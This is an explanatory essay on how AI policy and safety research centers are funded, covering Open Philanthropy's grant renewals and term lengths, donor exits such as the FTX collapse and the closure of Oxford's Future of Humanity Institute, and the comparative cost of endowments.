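When Open Philanthropy began making grants, it expected to review each one in depth and publish the results. By 2018 it had replaced that plan with informal check-ins, which Morgan Davis described in *An Update to How We're Thinking About Grant Check-Ins* (2018). About every six months, a staff member phones the grantee to discuss what is working, what has been difficult and what comes next. Davis wrote that these calls play a central part in deciding whether to renew a grant and for how much.

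Open Philanthropy keeps its reviews light because it practices "hits-based giving". It funds many projects that will probably fail, in the hope that a few large successes will outweigh the failures. If a project had a 50 percent chance of working, its failure alone does not show that the grant was a mistake. So staff mostly record "updates", meaning news, such as a new paper or a filled job, that raises or lowers their expectations of a grant. They reserve "impact" for major milestones that they are reasonably confident made the world better or worse.

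At renewal, the investigator skips one of the internal approvals that a new grant needs. He or she tries to answer the questions left over from the first investigation, scores the original forecasts and judges whether more work is worthwhile. Davis gave no pass mark, and the examples suggest that none exists:

| Grantee | What had happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Fed Up, a campaign on interest-rate policy | Met 10 of the 12 regional Federal Reserve presidents | Renewed twice |
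| Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense | Published 33 recommendations, which Congress discussed | Renewed |
| Protect the People, which helped Haitian farmers find seasonal work in the US | Placed 58 farmers, against a goal of 150 | Not renewed |
| Niskanen Center, a think tank | No major news either way | Renewed |

Davis said the last kind of case is usual in policy work and in building new fields, where a group rarely succeeds or fails clearly within a single grant. CSET and CHAI both do this kind of work. Neither could earn a renewal by meeting a numerical target or know in advance which results would be enough, so the opinion of a few staff members at the funder mattered a great deal.

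The Haitian case may also be an example of a funder stopping too soon. After the grant ended, two of the participating farms secured 59 more visas. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it might have left before the program was established, although the farms may no longer have needed help.

Renewals were common in Open Philanthropy's early work on AI policy. Its *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* lists 37 grants from 2015 to 2020 that were at least partly for this work. Ten of them, to six organizations, are labeled "renewal". The Future of Life Institute received a grant every year from 2015 to 2018. CSET's five years of funding were generous by comparison. The list leaves out groups that asked for a renewal and did not get one, so it doesn't show how likely a center is to get one.

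Open Philanthropy also wrote there that its yearly spending on AI governance "fluctuates greatly", partly because its staff had more time for it in some years than in others. A center may therefore have to wait for a decision while the funder's staff are busy with other work.

Staff time was still scarce in 2026. In his letter that March, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, described a tension between giving more to existing grantees and helping to start new ones. New organizations take far more staff time per dollar at first, but in his experience they can achieve more later. He expected some teams to favor existing grantees and others to favor new ones. A center that wants a renewal is therefore competing with potential new organizations. Later in the year Coefficient Giving said it was encouraging its strongest grantees to plan for larger budgets, and that it would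 keep turning down many proposals, even good ones.

### How much of a budget one funder will pay

Open Philanthropy had no rule against supplying more than half of an organization's budget, though some people once believed it did. Its leadership was uneasy about being a dominant funder, and more so as its share approached 100 percent, but it paid more than half the costs of many organizations and sometimes 95 percent.

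The unease had two causes. An organization with one funder answers to very few people. It is also less free, because it may fear losing all its funding over a single disagreement.

Open Philanthropy sometimes calculated a "fair share" instead. It estimated how much money all suitable donors had for a given kind of work, then paid a share of the budget equal to its own share of that total, usually about two-thirds. At CSET, however, it supplied more than four-fifths of the money.

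Under this method, the founding funder's fair share falls as new donors enter the field, so it may offer a center less at renewal even if it likes the work as much as ever. The center then has to persuade the new donors to make up the difference.

A grantee can also limit how much of its budget comes from one funder. GiveWell decided in 2013 to ask Good Ventures for no more than 20 percent of its operating budget. GiveWell's *Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project* (2015) raised the limit to 50 percent for the costs of the Open Philanthropy Project, then part of GiveWell, and kept it at 20 percent for the work on top charities. The project made up about half of GiveWell's expenses, so Good Ventures could pay about 35 percent of the total. A center that opens with one donor's money can't adopt such a limit when it opens, but it could set one for its sixth year,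 so that its director would at least know how much to raise elsewhere and by when.

### Terms of two and three years

Several of the larger grants to AI policy and safety groups since 2021 were for only two or three years. Good Ventures' *Center for a New American Security* (2022) records $5,149,398 over three years for that Washington think tank's work on AI. Good Ventures lists a later grant of $8,324,325, also over three years. Its *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* (2025) records two years of general support for that think tank. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* lists a two-year grant in 2025 to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, for events and outreach. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's staff recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical AI safety lab.

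| Grantee | Year | Term | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI (founding) | 2016 | Five years | $5.6 million | $1.1 million |
| CSET (founding) | 2019 | Five years | $55 million | $11 million |
| CHAI (renewal) | 2021 | Five years | $12.0 million | $2.4 million |
| CSET (largest renewal) | 2021 | Three years | $38.9 million | $13.0 million |
| Center for a New American Security | 2022 | Three years | $5.1 million | $1.7 million |
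| Center for a New American Security | After 2022 | Three years | $8.3 million | $2.8 million |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | 2025 | Two years | $11.5 million | $5.8 million |
| FAR.AI (events and outreach) | 2025 | Two years | $6.7 million | $3.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | Three years | $68 million | $22.7 million |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Two years | Over $70 million | Over $35 million |

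Most of the recent grants pay more per year than either of CHAI's, despite their shorter terms. The shorter terms don't prove that the funder has given up on five-year grants, because the two groups in the table differ in recipient and purpose. The five-year grants all went to university centers, which have to support doctoral students for years. The recent grants went to independent nonprofits that were already running, and some were for one project inside a larger organization.

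Other foundations give short grants for AI policy. Carnegie Corporation's *Institute for Security and Technology, Inc* (2025) describes a 24-month grant to teach nuclear policy experts about AI. Hewlett's two grants to CSET were for 24 and 12 months.

A two-year grant is short for a center that is hiring. If finding a researcher takes the first six months, the researcher arrives with 18 months of guaranteed salary, and the director will probably be discussing the next grant within about six months of their arrival.

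Coefficient Giving can soften this by renewing early. Redwood received $36 million in November 2025, as Smith reported, so its next large grant came within about a year. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also received its April 2025 grant only a year after an earlier one. If this pattern lasts, funding will continue for longer than the stated terms, but grantees can't know that it will.

A funder may also pay a long commitment in installments. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22,732,096 from Coefficient Giving in October 2026, almost exactly a third of the $68 million renewal, so the funder seems to be paying by the year. The same page lists at least four smaller grants from Coefficient Giving since March 2025, including $8.5 million for general support or projects in April 2025 and $2.74 million for a data center tracker in March 2026. Someone estimating a center's future income from its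 list of donors could easily mistake one year's payment for the whole grant.

In *RyanCarey's Shortform*, Ryan Carey proposed grants of two to five years so that grantees would write fewer applications and funders would read fewer, which would save time for both. He thought the largest benefit would be job security, which people value more as they get older, particularly if they have children. By his account, even the largest organizations received Open Philanthropy money only every two to four years, while individuals typically got about 12 months of funding. His proposal would therefore change more for individual researchers than for a center like CHAI.

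### Can a grantee rely on an informal promise?

One critic of Open Philanthropy thought that grantees should give such promises little weight. In an online discussion of its grants to people changing careers, he advised them to negotiate for two or three years of money, or to find another funder to cover an extra year or two, even if Open Philanthropy had told them it would keep paying. He would also have largely discounted a promise of an exit grant, and promises from many other funders.

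The advice came from someone outside Open Philanthropy's staff, very probably Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. According to Longterm Wiki, he made a similar argument under his own name, saying that since about mid-2023, poor communication between Open Philanthropy and its donors had meant that a grant had to be obviously safe for the donors' reputation, not just safe. Open Philanthropy replied in writing but declined to join the recorded discussion.

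Mathieu Putz, an employee of the funder, wrote in the exchange about career grants that they were one-off by default, that most covered less than a year, and that he believed most recipients understood this. So the funder's stated position was more cautious than the promises the critic had in mind.

The critic's forecasts were not all good. He guessed, though he said he was quite unsure, that Redwood Research could no longer get money from Open Philanthropy, but Redwood has since won one of the largest grants in the field. He also had his own dispute with Open Philanthropy, which no longer supported his organization.

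His advice is still sensible, because the staff who make an informal promise do not control the money. Good Ventures itself decided to withdraw from several causes in 2024, and a staff member's sincere assurance could not have prevented that. Good Ventures told Open Philanthropy at the time that it had no plans to leave any entire focus area in the near term, which was some comfort to AI centers but set no date. A center's director can reasonably use an informal promise to decide whom to interview, but relying on one to sign a three-year employment contract is much riskier.

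### Funders that set an end date

The Leverhulme Trust, a British foundation that also supported Stuart Russell, gave £10 million over ten years for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, led from the University of Cambridge with Berkeley among its partners. The annual amount was close to that of Open Philanthropy's founding grant to CHAI, but the commitment was twice as long. The center opened in 2016, so its leaders knew from the start that the grant would run out around 2026. They could admit a doctoral student in the fifth year and still expect to fund the whole degree.

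A funder may keep supporting a center after the stated term ends. In 2018 the Nuffield Foundation, another British funder, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies how data and AI affect society, with £5 million over five years. It continued to support the institute after that. For planning purposes, a term like Nuffield's is closer to Open Philanthropy's practice than to Leverhulme's, because the center has to wait to learn whether more funding will follow.

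The Hewlett Foundation put a time limit on a whole program, the Cyber Initiative, which it started in 2014 to build up the field of cybersecurity policy. That November it gave $15 million each to Berkeley, MIT and Stanford. It later extended the initiative beyond its first five years and ended it in 2023. Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, which began with this money, outlived the program. When a foundation closes a program, it also loses or reassigns the staff who know the grantees, so even an excellent center may have nobody there to ask for a renewal. But all three universities had years to prepare, including the extra time from the extension.

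A funder can also announce its exit late. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended $1,866,559 for the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research and advocacy, and described it as an "exit grant" that would cover about one year of operations. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* notes that it followed another grant that April. The center had notice, but a year is little time to replace a main funder and much less than Leverhulme's grantees had.

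### The donors' own end date

Good Ventures has set no date for the end of its spend-down. In *Our Story*, Moskovitz and Tuna wrote that they would continue "until we've moved the last dollar out the door". Tuna told Stanford PACS that the couple were approaching "a spend-down rate" and trying to move faster. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife giving away their $20 billion fortune* (2025) reported the same aim and put the couple's giving for 2025 at more than $600 million.

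Some other donors have been more exact. Atlantic Philanthropies, the foundation of the businessman Chuck Feeney, planned to make its last grants in 2016. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundation Chiefs Spar on Question of Giving in Perpetuity*, Atlantic's president, Christopher Oechsli, defended spending everything by arguing that a very large sum at the right moment can change the course of a problem. Another foundation head replied that much of his work "needs the patience of very longtime commitments". For research centers, this means that a donor who is spending everything can fund a center like CSET at full size from the start, while a permanent foundation is more likely to still be making grants when the third or fourth renewal is due.

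Rapid progress in AI is one reason for the faster giving, though not the main one. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) put it second, after the expectation that Good Ventures and other donors would have more to give in future and before Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend sooner. The announcement was about global health, but it also said that Coefficient Giving was continuing to expand its work on AI quickly. The urgency is greater for AI safety itself. The head of that work said that money received today was worth more than money arriving in two years, because organizations need time to hire and grow.

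AI grants have grown sharply as a result. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new people in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. In 2026 it was on course to commit more than $1 billion, including $352 million in August.

Even the funder did not expect this. In March 2026 Berger had warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. Something similar happened in global health. Coefficient Giving had promised $300 million over three years to the charities GiveWell recommends, and in December 2025 it renewed that commitment early, with $175 million for the following year, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025). Seven months later it raised the $175 million to $1 billion and called the increase a one-off. In a later announcement Otis Reid, who leads its global health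 work, added commitments of $3.5 billion to the same charities for 2027 and 2028, an average of $1.75 billion a year.

Grantees did better than all of those forecasts predicted, but the same causes could also leave them worse off. GiveWell reported that one reason for the December 2025 renewal was the growth of Good Ventures' wealth, which did not depend on any charity's performance. Coefficient Giving says that much of the money it expects depends on extremely volatile assets and may never arrive. The Next Web pointed out that AI safety faces a particular danger, because a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink the budget for checking their work at the same time. A center could then lose its renewal in the same year that every other center funded from AI wealth is looking for money.

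### Which practice is better for a center?

The best argument for leaving renewal open is that nobody knows at the start how a center will turn out. Open Philanthropy gave CHAI only even odds of early success. If it had promised Russell the $7 million a year in his plan, much of the money would have sat unused. Leaving renewal open also let Open Philanthropy increase its support for CSET after two years, when the center had hired quickly and produced a lot.

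This freedom creates problems for the center. Its director has to plan for both renewal and the funder's exit, and its researchers may avoid conclusions that could annoy the people who decide on the next grant. Other donors may also hold back if they assume that the founding funder will go on paying. A fixed end date removes that assumption and gives the director a clear reason to ask other donors for money early. But staff may start to leave before the date arrives, and a funder that keeps to it may have to stop supporting a center that is doing well.

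How much warning a center gets probably matters more than whether its funder leaves renewal open or sets an end date. CSET had no promise of renewal, but it still had more than two years of its founding term left when the largest new grant arrived in August 2021. The Center for AI Safety had a definite end date and about one year of money.

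## Why do centers lose their funding or close?

How much a warning helps a center depends on why the money is stopping. If a donor has lost interest, the center can use the time to look for another donor. A bankrupt donor rarely gives any warning. If the host university objects to the center, a new donor may not help, because the university can refuse to hire anyone with the new money. A longer grant would therefore have helped in only some of the cases below.

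### The donor changes its mind

In 2024, Good Ventures dropped several sub-causes because its leaders were overstretched, and it also paused entering new causes. The dropped sub-causes accounted for less than 5 percent of its yearly grantmaking and less than 10 percent of any one focus area.

Those percentages are shares of the donor's giving. At Good Ventures' 2025 rate, 5 percent would be about $30 million, or two years of CSET's spending. A change that was small for the donor could therefore remove most of the income of a group that worked only on one of the dropped sub-causes.

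Good Ventures told the affected grantees before it published the decision and apologized for any harm to them. It acknowledged that it was very likely passing up good opportunities and hoped other donors would fund some of them. Open Philanthropy apologized separately for the surprise and for its part in not anticipating it. It also called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk, especially in its work on global catastrophic risks, which includes AI.

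Neither announcement listed all the sub-causes, but readers pieced together a list: the welfare of wild animals, the welfare of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing, and digital minds (whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally). Open Philanthropy described digital minds as a field that its staff had wanted to explore but Good Ventures did not plan to fund, so the decision was closer to refusing to enter that field than to leaving it.

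One critic suspected from the wording of the apology that the exits had been too quick. He didn't think past grants oblige a funder to keep giving, but he argued that a funder that has paid for much of a small field has helped make it dependent, and so should be patient when it leaves. He compared the exits to mass layoffs, for which American rules require more notice because many people start looking for similar jobs in the same place at once. Grantees that lose the same funder at the same time also have to approach the same few donors.

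Dustin Moskovitz joined the discussion, though he explained his choice of causes more than the speed of the exits. He wrote that every cause he funds takes some of his attention and brings some criticism, and that he found this harder to accept for work that had not convinced him. He would have preferred that a donor who felt strongly about insect welfare take over that work. He also agreed that the search for other donors had lost valuable time, and accepted much of the responsibility.

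Another participant said some of the dropped work was related to AI, but there appears to be no record of an AI center closing because of the cuts. The effect on centers was probably less direct. Open Philanthropy expected its staff to set a higher bar for any grant likely to need much of the donors' attention, so a center doing controversial work could now lose a grant before the donors had considered it.

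Good Ventures partly reversed the decision a little over a year later, in October 2025, when it became willing to fund work on digital minds again. It would also consider, case by case, a wider range of proposals on right-of-center AI policy and on humanity's long-term future. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a big change, because by then it was working with more donors besides Good Ventures.

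A longer grant could have helped. A center on digital minds with two years of signed funding could have kept going until the donors reconsidered, provided they kept paying what they had already promised. A center with six months of funding would probably have had to lay people off before then. Nobody could have known in 2024 that the decision would be so short-lived, but a center with long-term funding doesn't need to predict such changes.

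### The donor fails

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 to support work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. Most of its money came from Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. FTX collapsed nine months later. On November 10 the fund's staff resigned in an open letter, saying the fund would probably be unable to honor many of its committed grants (Fortune, 2022). FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

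The people who had run the Future Fund wrote that they had fundamental questions about "the legitimacy and integrity of the business operations" behind its money. A second article in Fortune (2022) described the status of all the fund's grants as unclear several days after the collapse. One of the grants was $15 million to Longview, which advises donors and makes grants itself, so the uncertainty could also affect groups that had never applied to the fund.

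Some grantees did not receive the money the Future Fund had promised, while others tried to repay their grants before anyone could order them to, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report. Under American bankruptcy law, the people managing a failed company's estate can try to recover payments from the two years before the bankruptcy if the company was insolvent at the time and received nothing of comparable value in return. A donor normally receives nothing comparable for a grant. The Future Fund was only nine months old, so all its grants fell within the two years.

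FTX's payments could be large for an AI organization. It paid the Center for AI Safety $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to an October 2023 court filing in which the FTX estate's lawyers sought records about the money. That was about three and a half times the exit grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for the center in October 2023.

A longer commitment from FTX would not have protected its grantees. When a donor goes bankrupt partway through a five-year grant, the center can at best file a claim for the unpaid part, and the bankruptcy estate may try to recover the part already paid. Payment in advance protects a center if a donor loses interest, but in this case it could have increased the amount the estate might try to recover. A center is safer with a second donor whose wealth comes from a different source, and with a reserve that was not built from the failed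 donor's grants.

For a few months, FTX had looked like that second donor. Moskovitz wrote in 2024 that its arrival had felt like the beginning of a field with several large funders, and that he became fixated on the problem again once FTX was gone. But the judgment of FTX's Future Fund was never entirely separate from Open Philanthropy's. The fund's chief executive, Nick Beckstead, had previously investigated grants for Open Philanthropy. A center he had turned down there might also have been turned down by the Future Fund, even if FTX had survived.

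### The founder leaves or dies

CSET kept its main funder when its founding director left in 2021. The risk is greater when the founder is also a main donor.

OpenAI began as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015 and announced that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and other backers had committed $1 billion. It expected to spend only a tiny fraction of that over the next few years. In March 2024, OpenAI said the nonprofit had raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors, together roughly one-seventh of the amount announced.

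OpenAI says that Musk withheld funding during a dispute over who would control the organization, and that Reid Hoffman, another original backer, paid for salaries and operations in the meantime. Musk left the board in February 2018. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had a reason to play down his contribution and make his conduct look bad. But even if he had given twice as much as OpenAI reported, the total would still have been less than a fifth of the pledge.

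OpenAI's founders never paid the full billion dollars they had pledged, and a longer pledge would not have changed that. Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET and CHAI were more dependable because each named a recipient and an amount. A signed agreement might have brought OpenAI more of the money, but probably not enough. In 2017 it had concluded that it would need billions of dollars a year, mostly for computing power, and in 2019 it set up a company that could take money from investors. OpenAI survived because it stopped depending on gifts, which most policy centers cannot do.

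Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, started the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle in 2014 and died in October 2018. Ai2 is still running eight years later, so an institute can survive its founder's death if his wealth remains available to it. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, stepped down in 2026. In November, Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and another $1.8 million in cloud computing credits, according to *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026).

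Google's gift is project support, which Ai2 is using to develop an open-source model that simulates the atmosphere and the ocean together, for climate projections of five to 50 years. The gift isn't evidence that Allen's estate has cut its own funding, because an institute with a strong climate group might attract Google's money whether or not the estate had cut back.

The estate's wealth still pays for AI research, though not only at Ai2. The Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation created from Allen's estate, supports a project to design new biology with AI, described in the Allen Institute's *New AI BioDesign accelerator combines experimental biology and artificial intelligence*. The Allen Institute, which is separate from Ai2, runs the project with the University of Washington and the Fred Hutch Cancer Center. Clarridge (2026), in *Seattle researchers want AI to design biology beyond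 nature*, put the project's size at $95 million, about 14 times Google's gift to Ai2.

People who take over a founder's money may rank projects differently from the founder, even if they care about the same subjects. A signed grant with several years left would give a center time to persuade them to keep funding it, but they could still stop when the grant ends.

### The host university blocks the money

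Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on April 16, 2024, after years of having money it could not fully use. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded it in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects and the largest risks to them, including AI. It began as a three-year project with money from the technology entrepreneur James Martin.

Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, gave an insider's history of the institute. Anders Sandberg worked there from 2006 and warned readers that his account was neither unbiased nor complete. These were some of the largest sources of its money:

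| Period | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Oxford Martin School | £1.3 million |
| 2012–2014 | Oxford Martin School | £1.2 million |
| 2013–2016 | Amlin, a reinsurance company | £0.9 million |
| 2017 | Open Philanthropy | £1.6 million |
| 2018 | Open Philanthropy | £13.3 million |

In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills. The 2018 grant was about ten times what the Martin School had given in the first seven years. It came from what was then the largest donation in the history of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute. Just before the pandemic FHI had about 40 staff, so £13.3 million would have been more than £330,000 each.

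A large part of the grant went unspent, which Sandberg blamed on the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires and, later, its hiring freezes. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's (FHI) closing statement, a freeze on hiring and fundraising began in 2020. In April 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended more money for FHI's Research Scholars Programme, which gave young researchers two-year posts, but the program still could not take on new scholars.

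The paperwork was slow even after the university had approved a grant. Staff once counted 308 emails that they had to read or write before the faculty let them use one small grant, and jokingly named that amount "the Oxford." According to the journalist Tom Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, FHI researcher Jan Kulveit had led a project to forecast the spread of COVID-19 and had an offer of philanthropic money to expand it to the whole world. The university found the money too difficult to accept, partly because it would have paid for outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. CHAI had been able to get engineers through a separate nonprofit, BERI.

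Because of the freeze, the institute gradually lost its staff. By June 2022 it had no more staff than in 2017, before the largest grant arrived. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, a researcher there, learned of the closure in March 2024, when a university IT worker told him he would have to return his computer.

#### What each side blamed

The faculty had complaints of its own. According to Ough, FHI's staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system, traveled without risk assessments and once left the faculty paying for a visitor's SIM card. These faults were minor, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who used to work at FHI, wrote that during his time the institute "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative." FHI had also grown larger than the faculty that housed it, and it employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers.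 The faculty cared most about papers in leading journals, while FHI cared most about ideas that might improve the world.

Sandberg accepted part of the blame. He wrote that FHI had put too little effort into university politics, had several times badly misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take its messages, and had kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. When Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the scholars program, resigned in August 2021, he wrote in a letter to Bostrom and the staff that Bostrom had put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. The letter reached the faculty, and Bostrom thought it set FHI back by about a year.

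Open Philanthropy was FHI's largest donor, but it could do little about any of this and could not make Oxford hire anyone. FHI asked it to urge the university's vice-chancellor to give the institute more independence, and staff told Ough that the request was poorly received.

In January 2023, a racist email that Bostrom had written in 1996 became public, and he apologized for it. Oxford suspended him while it investigated. The university considered FHI's future a matter for its director and would not discuss it with his staff during the suspension, so the institute had no one to speak for it. In August, Oxford told Bostrom that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. Bostrom said the university later told him that the email had played no part in the closure. The email cannot have caused the original freeze, which began more than two years before it became public,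 but the suspension took up months when the institute had little time left.

Oxford gave only a brief public explanation for closing FHI. A spokesperson told the student newspaper Cherwell that it had been a "difficult decision" and praised the institute's contribution. The university wrote to Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research." Bostrom says the university's stated reason was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute, and Oxford has not contradicted him.

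Most of the detail comes from FHI's side. The faculty's chair declined Ough's request for an interview, and former staff were the most willing to talk. Their claim that the faculty set out to strangle the institute is therefore uncertain. The unspent grant and the freeze are much better established, and they rule out a lack of money as the main cause.

A longer grant would not have saved FHI and might only have left more money unspent. Leaving Oxford might have worked. FHI's program on the governance of AI, by then its largest team, left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions and did well as an independent organization, the Centre for the Governance of AI. FHI's senior staff discussed moving to a college or to the physics faculty. They also considered leaving Oxford, but were reluctant to give up their connection with it. Bostrom later wished he had closed the institute himself in 2019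 or 2020.

### The Global Priorities Institute

Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy also housed the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), founded in 2018, whose interests were similar to FHI's. GPI studied how to do the most good, mainly through philosophy and economics, and its researchers also wrote about risks from AI. Former FHI staff, and Ough in November 2024, pointed to GPI as evidence that an organization similar to FHI could survive in the same faculty. GPI could hire at a time when FHI could not, and it produced more conventional academic work.

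The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) closed at the end of July 2025, 15 months after FHI. Its published history lists its papers, workshops and former students' new posts but gives no reason for the closure. So the comparison with FHI still suggests that a good relationship with the faculty helped GPI to hire, but not that it was enough to keep an institute open.

GPI's funding had looked stable, with four grants totaling almost £6.9 million. Longterm Wiki's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* lists an early grant of £2.4 million over five years, paid in annual installments. Open Philanthropy later recommended about £2.1 million for operating costs, then made two further grants totaling £2.4 million. Some of the money went through Effective Ventures Foundation, a charity outside the university, so GPI depended less than FHI on Oxford's handling of its grants.

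Money may still have played a part. Before the closure, GPI's departing director wrote that funding had become harder to get, which affected some decisions. But she also wrote that Open Philanthropy had never been GPI's only funder, and that GPI had cut back a fellowship for doctoral students mainly because it took too much of the researchers' time. She expected most of the institute's influence to come from researchers at other universities. If its leaders came to think the field no longer needed a central institute, they could have closed it even with money available. The public evidence doesn't show which explanation is right, or whether a longer grant would have helped.

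Neither closure meant that Oxford had rejected the donor or the subject. In March 2025, almost a year after FHI closed, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of £4.25 million over four years to the university for a program on the technical side of AI governance. Good Ventures' *University of Oxford — Oxford AI Governance Initiative* lists the grant at $5.4 million. The program is part of an initiative of the Oxford Martin School, FHI's first funder, rather than the Faculty of Philosophy. For a donor choosing a host at Oxford, the part of the university that employs the staff may matter more than the university's name.

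| Case | Cause | Notice given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures' dropped sub-causes | Donors narrowed their giving in 2024 | Grantees heard before the public; length of notice unpublished | No AI center known to have closed; some areas open again from October 2025 |
| FTX Future Fund | Donor's company went bankrupt in November 2022 | None | Some grants unpaid, others at risk of recovery |
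| OpenAI's founding pledge | Backers paid only part of it, and Musk left | No public record of any | A company able to take investors' money, from 2019 |
| Allen Institute for AI | Founder died in 2018 | None | Still open |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Faculty froze hiring and fundraising | More than three years from the freeze; a few months from the decision on contracts | Closed in April 2024 |
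| Global Priorities Institute | No public reason | Unpublished | Closed in July 2025 |

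## Would an endowment be better than renewals?

An endowment would protect a center from a donor who loses interest, but it costs almost three times as much as a fund that pays the same yearly budget for ten years. Whether the protection is worth the extra cost depends mostly on how much the center's work will matter after those ten years. It also depends on the host university, which would normally own the endowment.

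### What an endowment costs

An endowment that pays a yearly budget B forever, at a payout rate s, must hold B/s.

A term fund that has to last T years and earns a real return r (a return after inflation) must start with:

B × (1 − (1 + r)^−T) / r

The formula adds up the amounts the fund must set aside today to make T yearly payments, each at the end of the year. As T grows, (1 + r)^−T shrinks toward zero and the total approaches B/r, the cost of an endowment whose payout rate equals its real return.

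The table uses 4.5 percent for both rates. The budgets are CSET's average funding from Open Philanthropy, the yearly average of CHAI's renewal, and the budget Stuart Russell once planned for CHAI.

| How long the money lasts | $15 million a year (CSET) | $2.4 million a year (CHAI) | $7 million a year (CHAI as planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | $66 million | $11 million | $31 million |
| 10 years | $119 million | $19 million | $55 million |
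| 20 years | $195 million | $31 million | $91 million |
| 30 years | $244 million | $39 million | $114 million |
| Forever | $333 million | $53 million | $156 million |

Endowing CSET permanently would cost about $215 million more than funding it for ten years. If the donor kept that $215 million and invested it at the same return, it would grow to $333 million after ten years. That would be enough to endow the center then, and the donor would have ten years of evidence about whether the center deserves it. So the donor loses nothing financially by waiting, but the center bears the risk that by then the donor will have lost the money, died or changed its mind. Paying the extra $215 million now would remove that risk.

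The founding grants would have provided very little annual income as endowments. CSET's $55 million would have paid about $2.5 million a year, enough for eight to ten employees at the center's likely cost per person. CHAI's $5.6 million would have paid $250,000 a year.

Few institutions of any kind cover all their spending from an endowment. Baum (2025), in *Congress Has Increased the Tax on College and University Endowments*, cites a 2019 analysis that put Princeton's endowment at about 12 times its annual budget, Harvard's at 7 times and MIT's at 4. A fully endowed CSET would have a far larger endowment relative to its budget than any of them.

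### What endowments earn and spend

The best recent figures come from the *2025 NACUBO-Commonfund Study of Endowments*, a survey of 657 colleges, universities and related foundations by an association of university finance officers and an investment firm. In the year to June 2025, these institutions spent an average of 4.9 percent of their endowments, slightly more than the 4.7 percent their policies set. The median endowment was $253.6 million, so CSET alone would need a larger endowment than half of these institutions have to support all their activities.

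Their investments returned 10.9 percent that year, 7.7 percent a year over ten years and 6.6 percent a year over 25 years, before inflation. American consumer prices rose about 2.5 percent a year over those 25 years, so the real return was about 4 percent a year. At a payout rate of 4 percent, CSET would need an endowment of $375 million instead of $333 million.

A fund that earned 4 percent after inflation and paid out 4.9 percent would lose a fifth or more of its buying power in 25 years. Universities can cover such losses with new gifts, which totaled nearly $14 billion in 2025, according to the survey. A center with one donor may never receive another gift to its endowment.

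An endowment can't spend everything it earns, because it has to keep up with inflation. If a fund earns 7 percent while prices rise 2.5 percent, it can pay out about 4.4 percent and must reinvest the rest. According to NACUBO and Commonfund, many endowments therefore aim for a return of inflation plus 5 percent. After ten years of 2.5 percent inflation, a center receiving a flat $15 million a year could buy only what $11.7 million buys today. After 25 years, it could buy only what $8.1 million buys today.

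Salaries in AI may also rise faster than prices. If a center's costs grow at a rate g above inflation, its endowment has to hold B/(r − g). With g at 1 percent, CSET's endowment rises from $333 million to $429 million, while the ten-year fund rises only from $119 million to $124 million. The size of an endowment depends on assumptions about costs and returns over many decades, so a small error in either makes a large difference to the amount needed.

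Poor returns in the early years do more damage than the long-term average suggests, because the fund has to sell investments to pay salaries before prices recover. Suppose CSET's $333 million earned nothing after inflation for ten years. If the center kept spending $15 million a year, it would have $183 million left. If returns then went back to 4.5 percent, that would support about $8 million a year permanently, or the full budget for another 18 years. If the center instead cut spending each year to 4.5 percent of what remained, the fund would hold $210 million after ten years, but the budget would have fallen by more than a third. A fund meant to last ten years would run out just before the end of year eight if it also earned nothing after inflation.

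A term fund can avoid some of this risk by holding safer investments, though it will need more money at the start. At a real return of 2 percent, funding ten years of CSET's budget would require about $135 million.

### What American law allows

Nearly every American state has adopted a version of the *Uniform Prudent Management of Institutional Funds Act* (UPMIFA), which the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws issued in 2006. It covers money that a charity can't spend in full right away under the terms of the gift instrument, the written record of what the donor and the charity agreed. Money that a university or nonprofit sets aside on its own initiative is not legally an endowment fund, even if the institution calls it one, and a later board can spend it.

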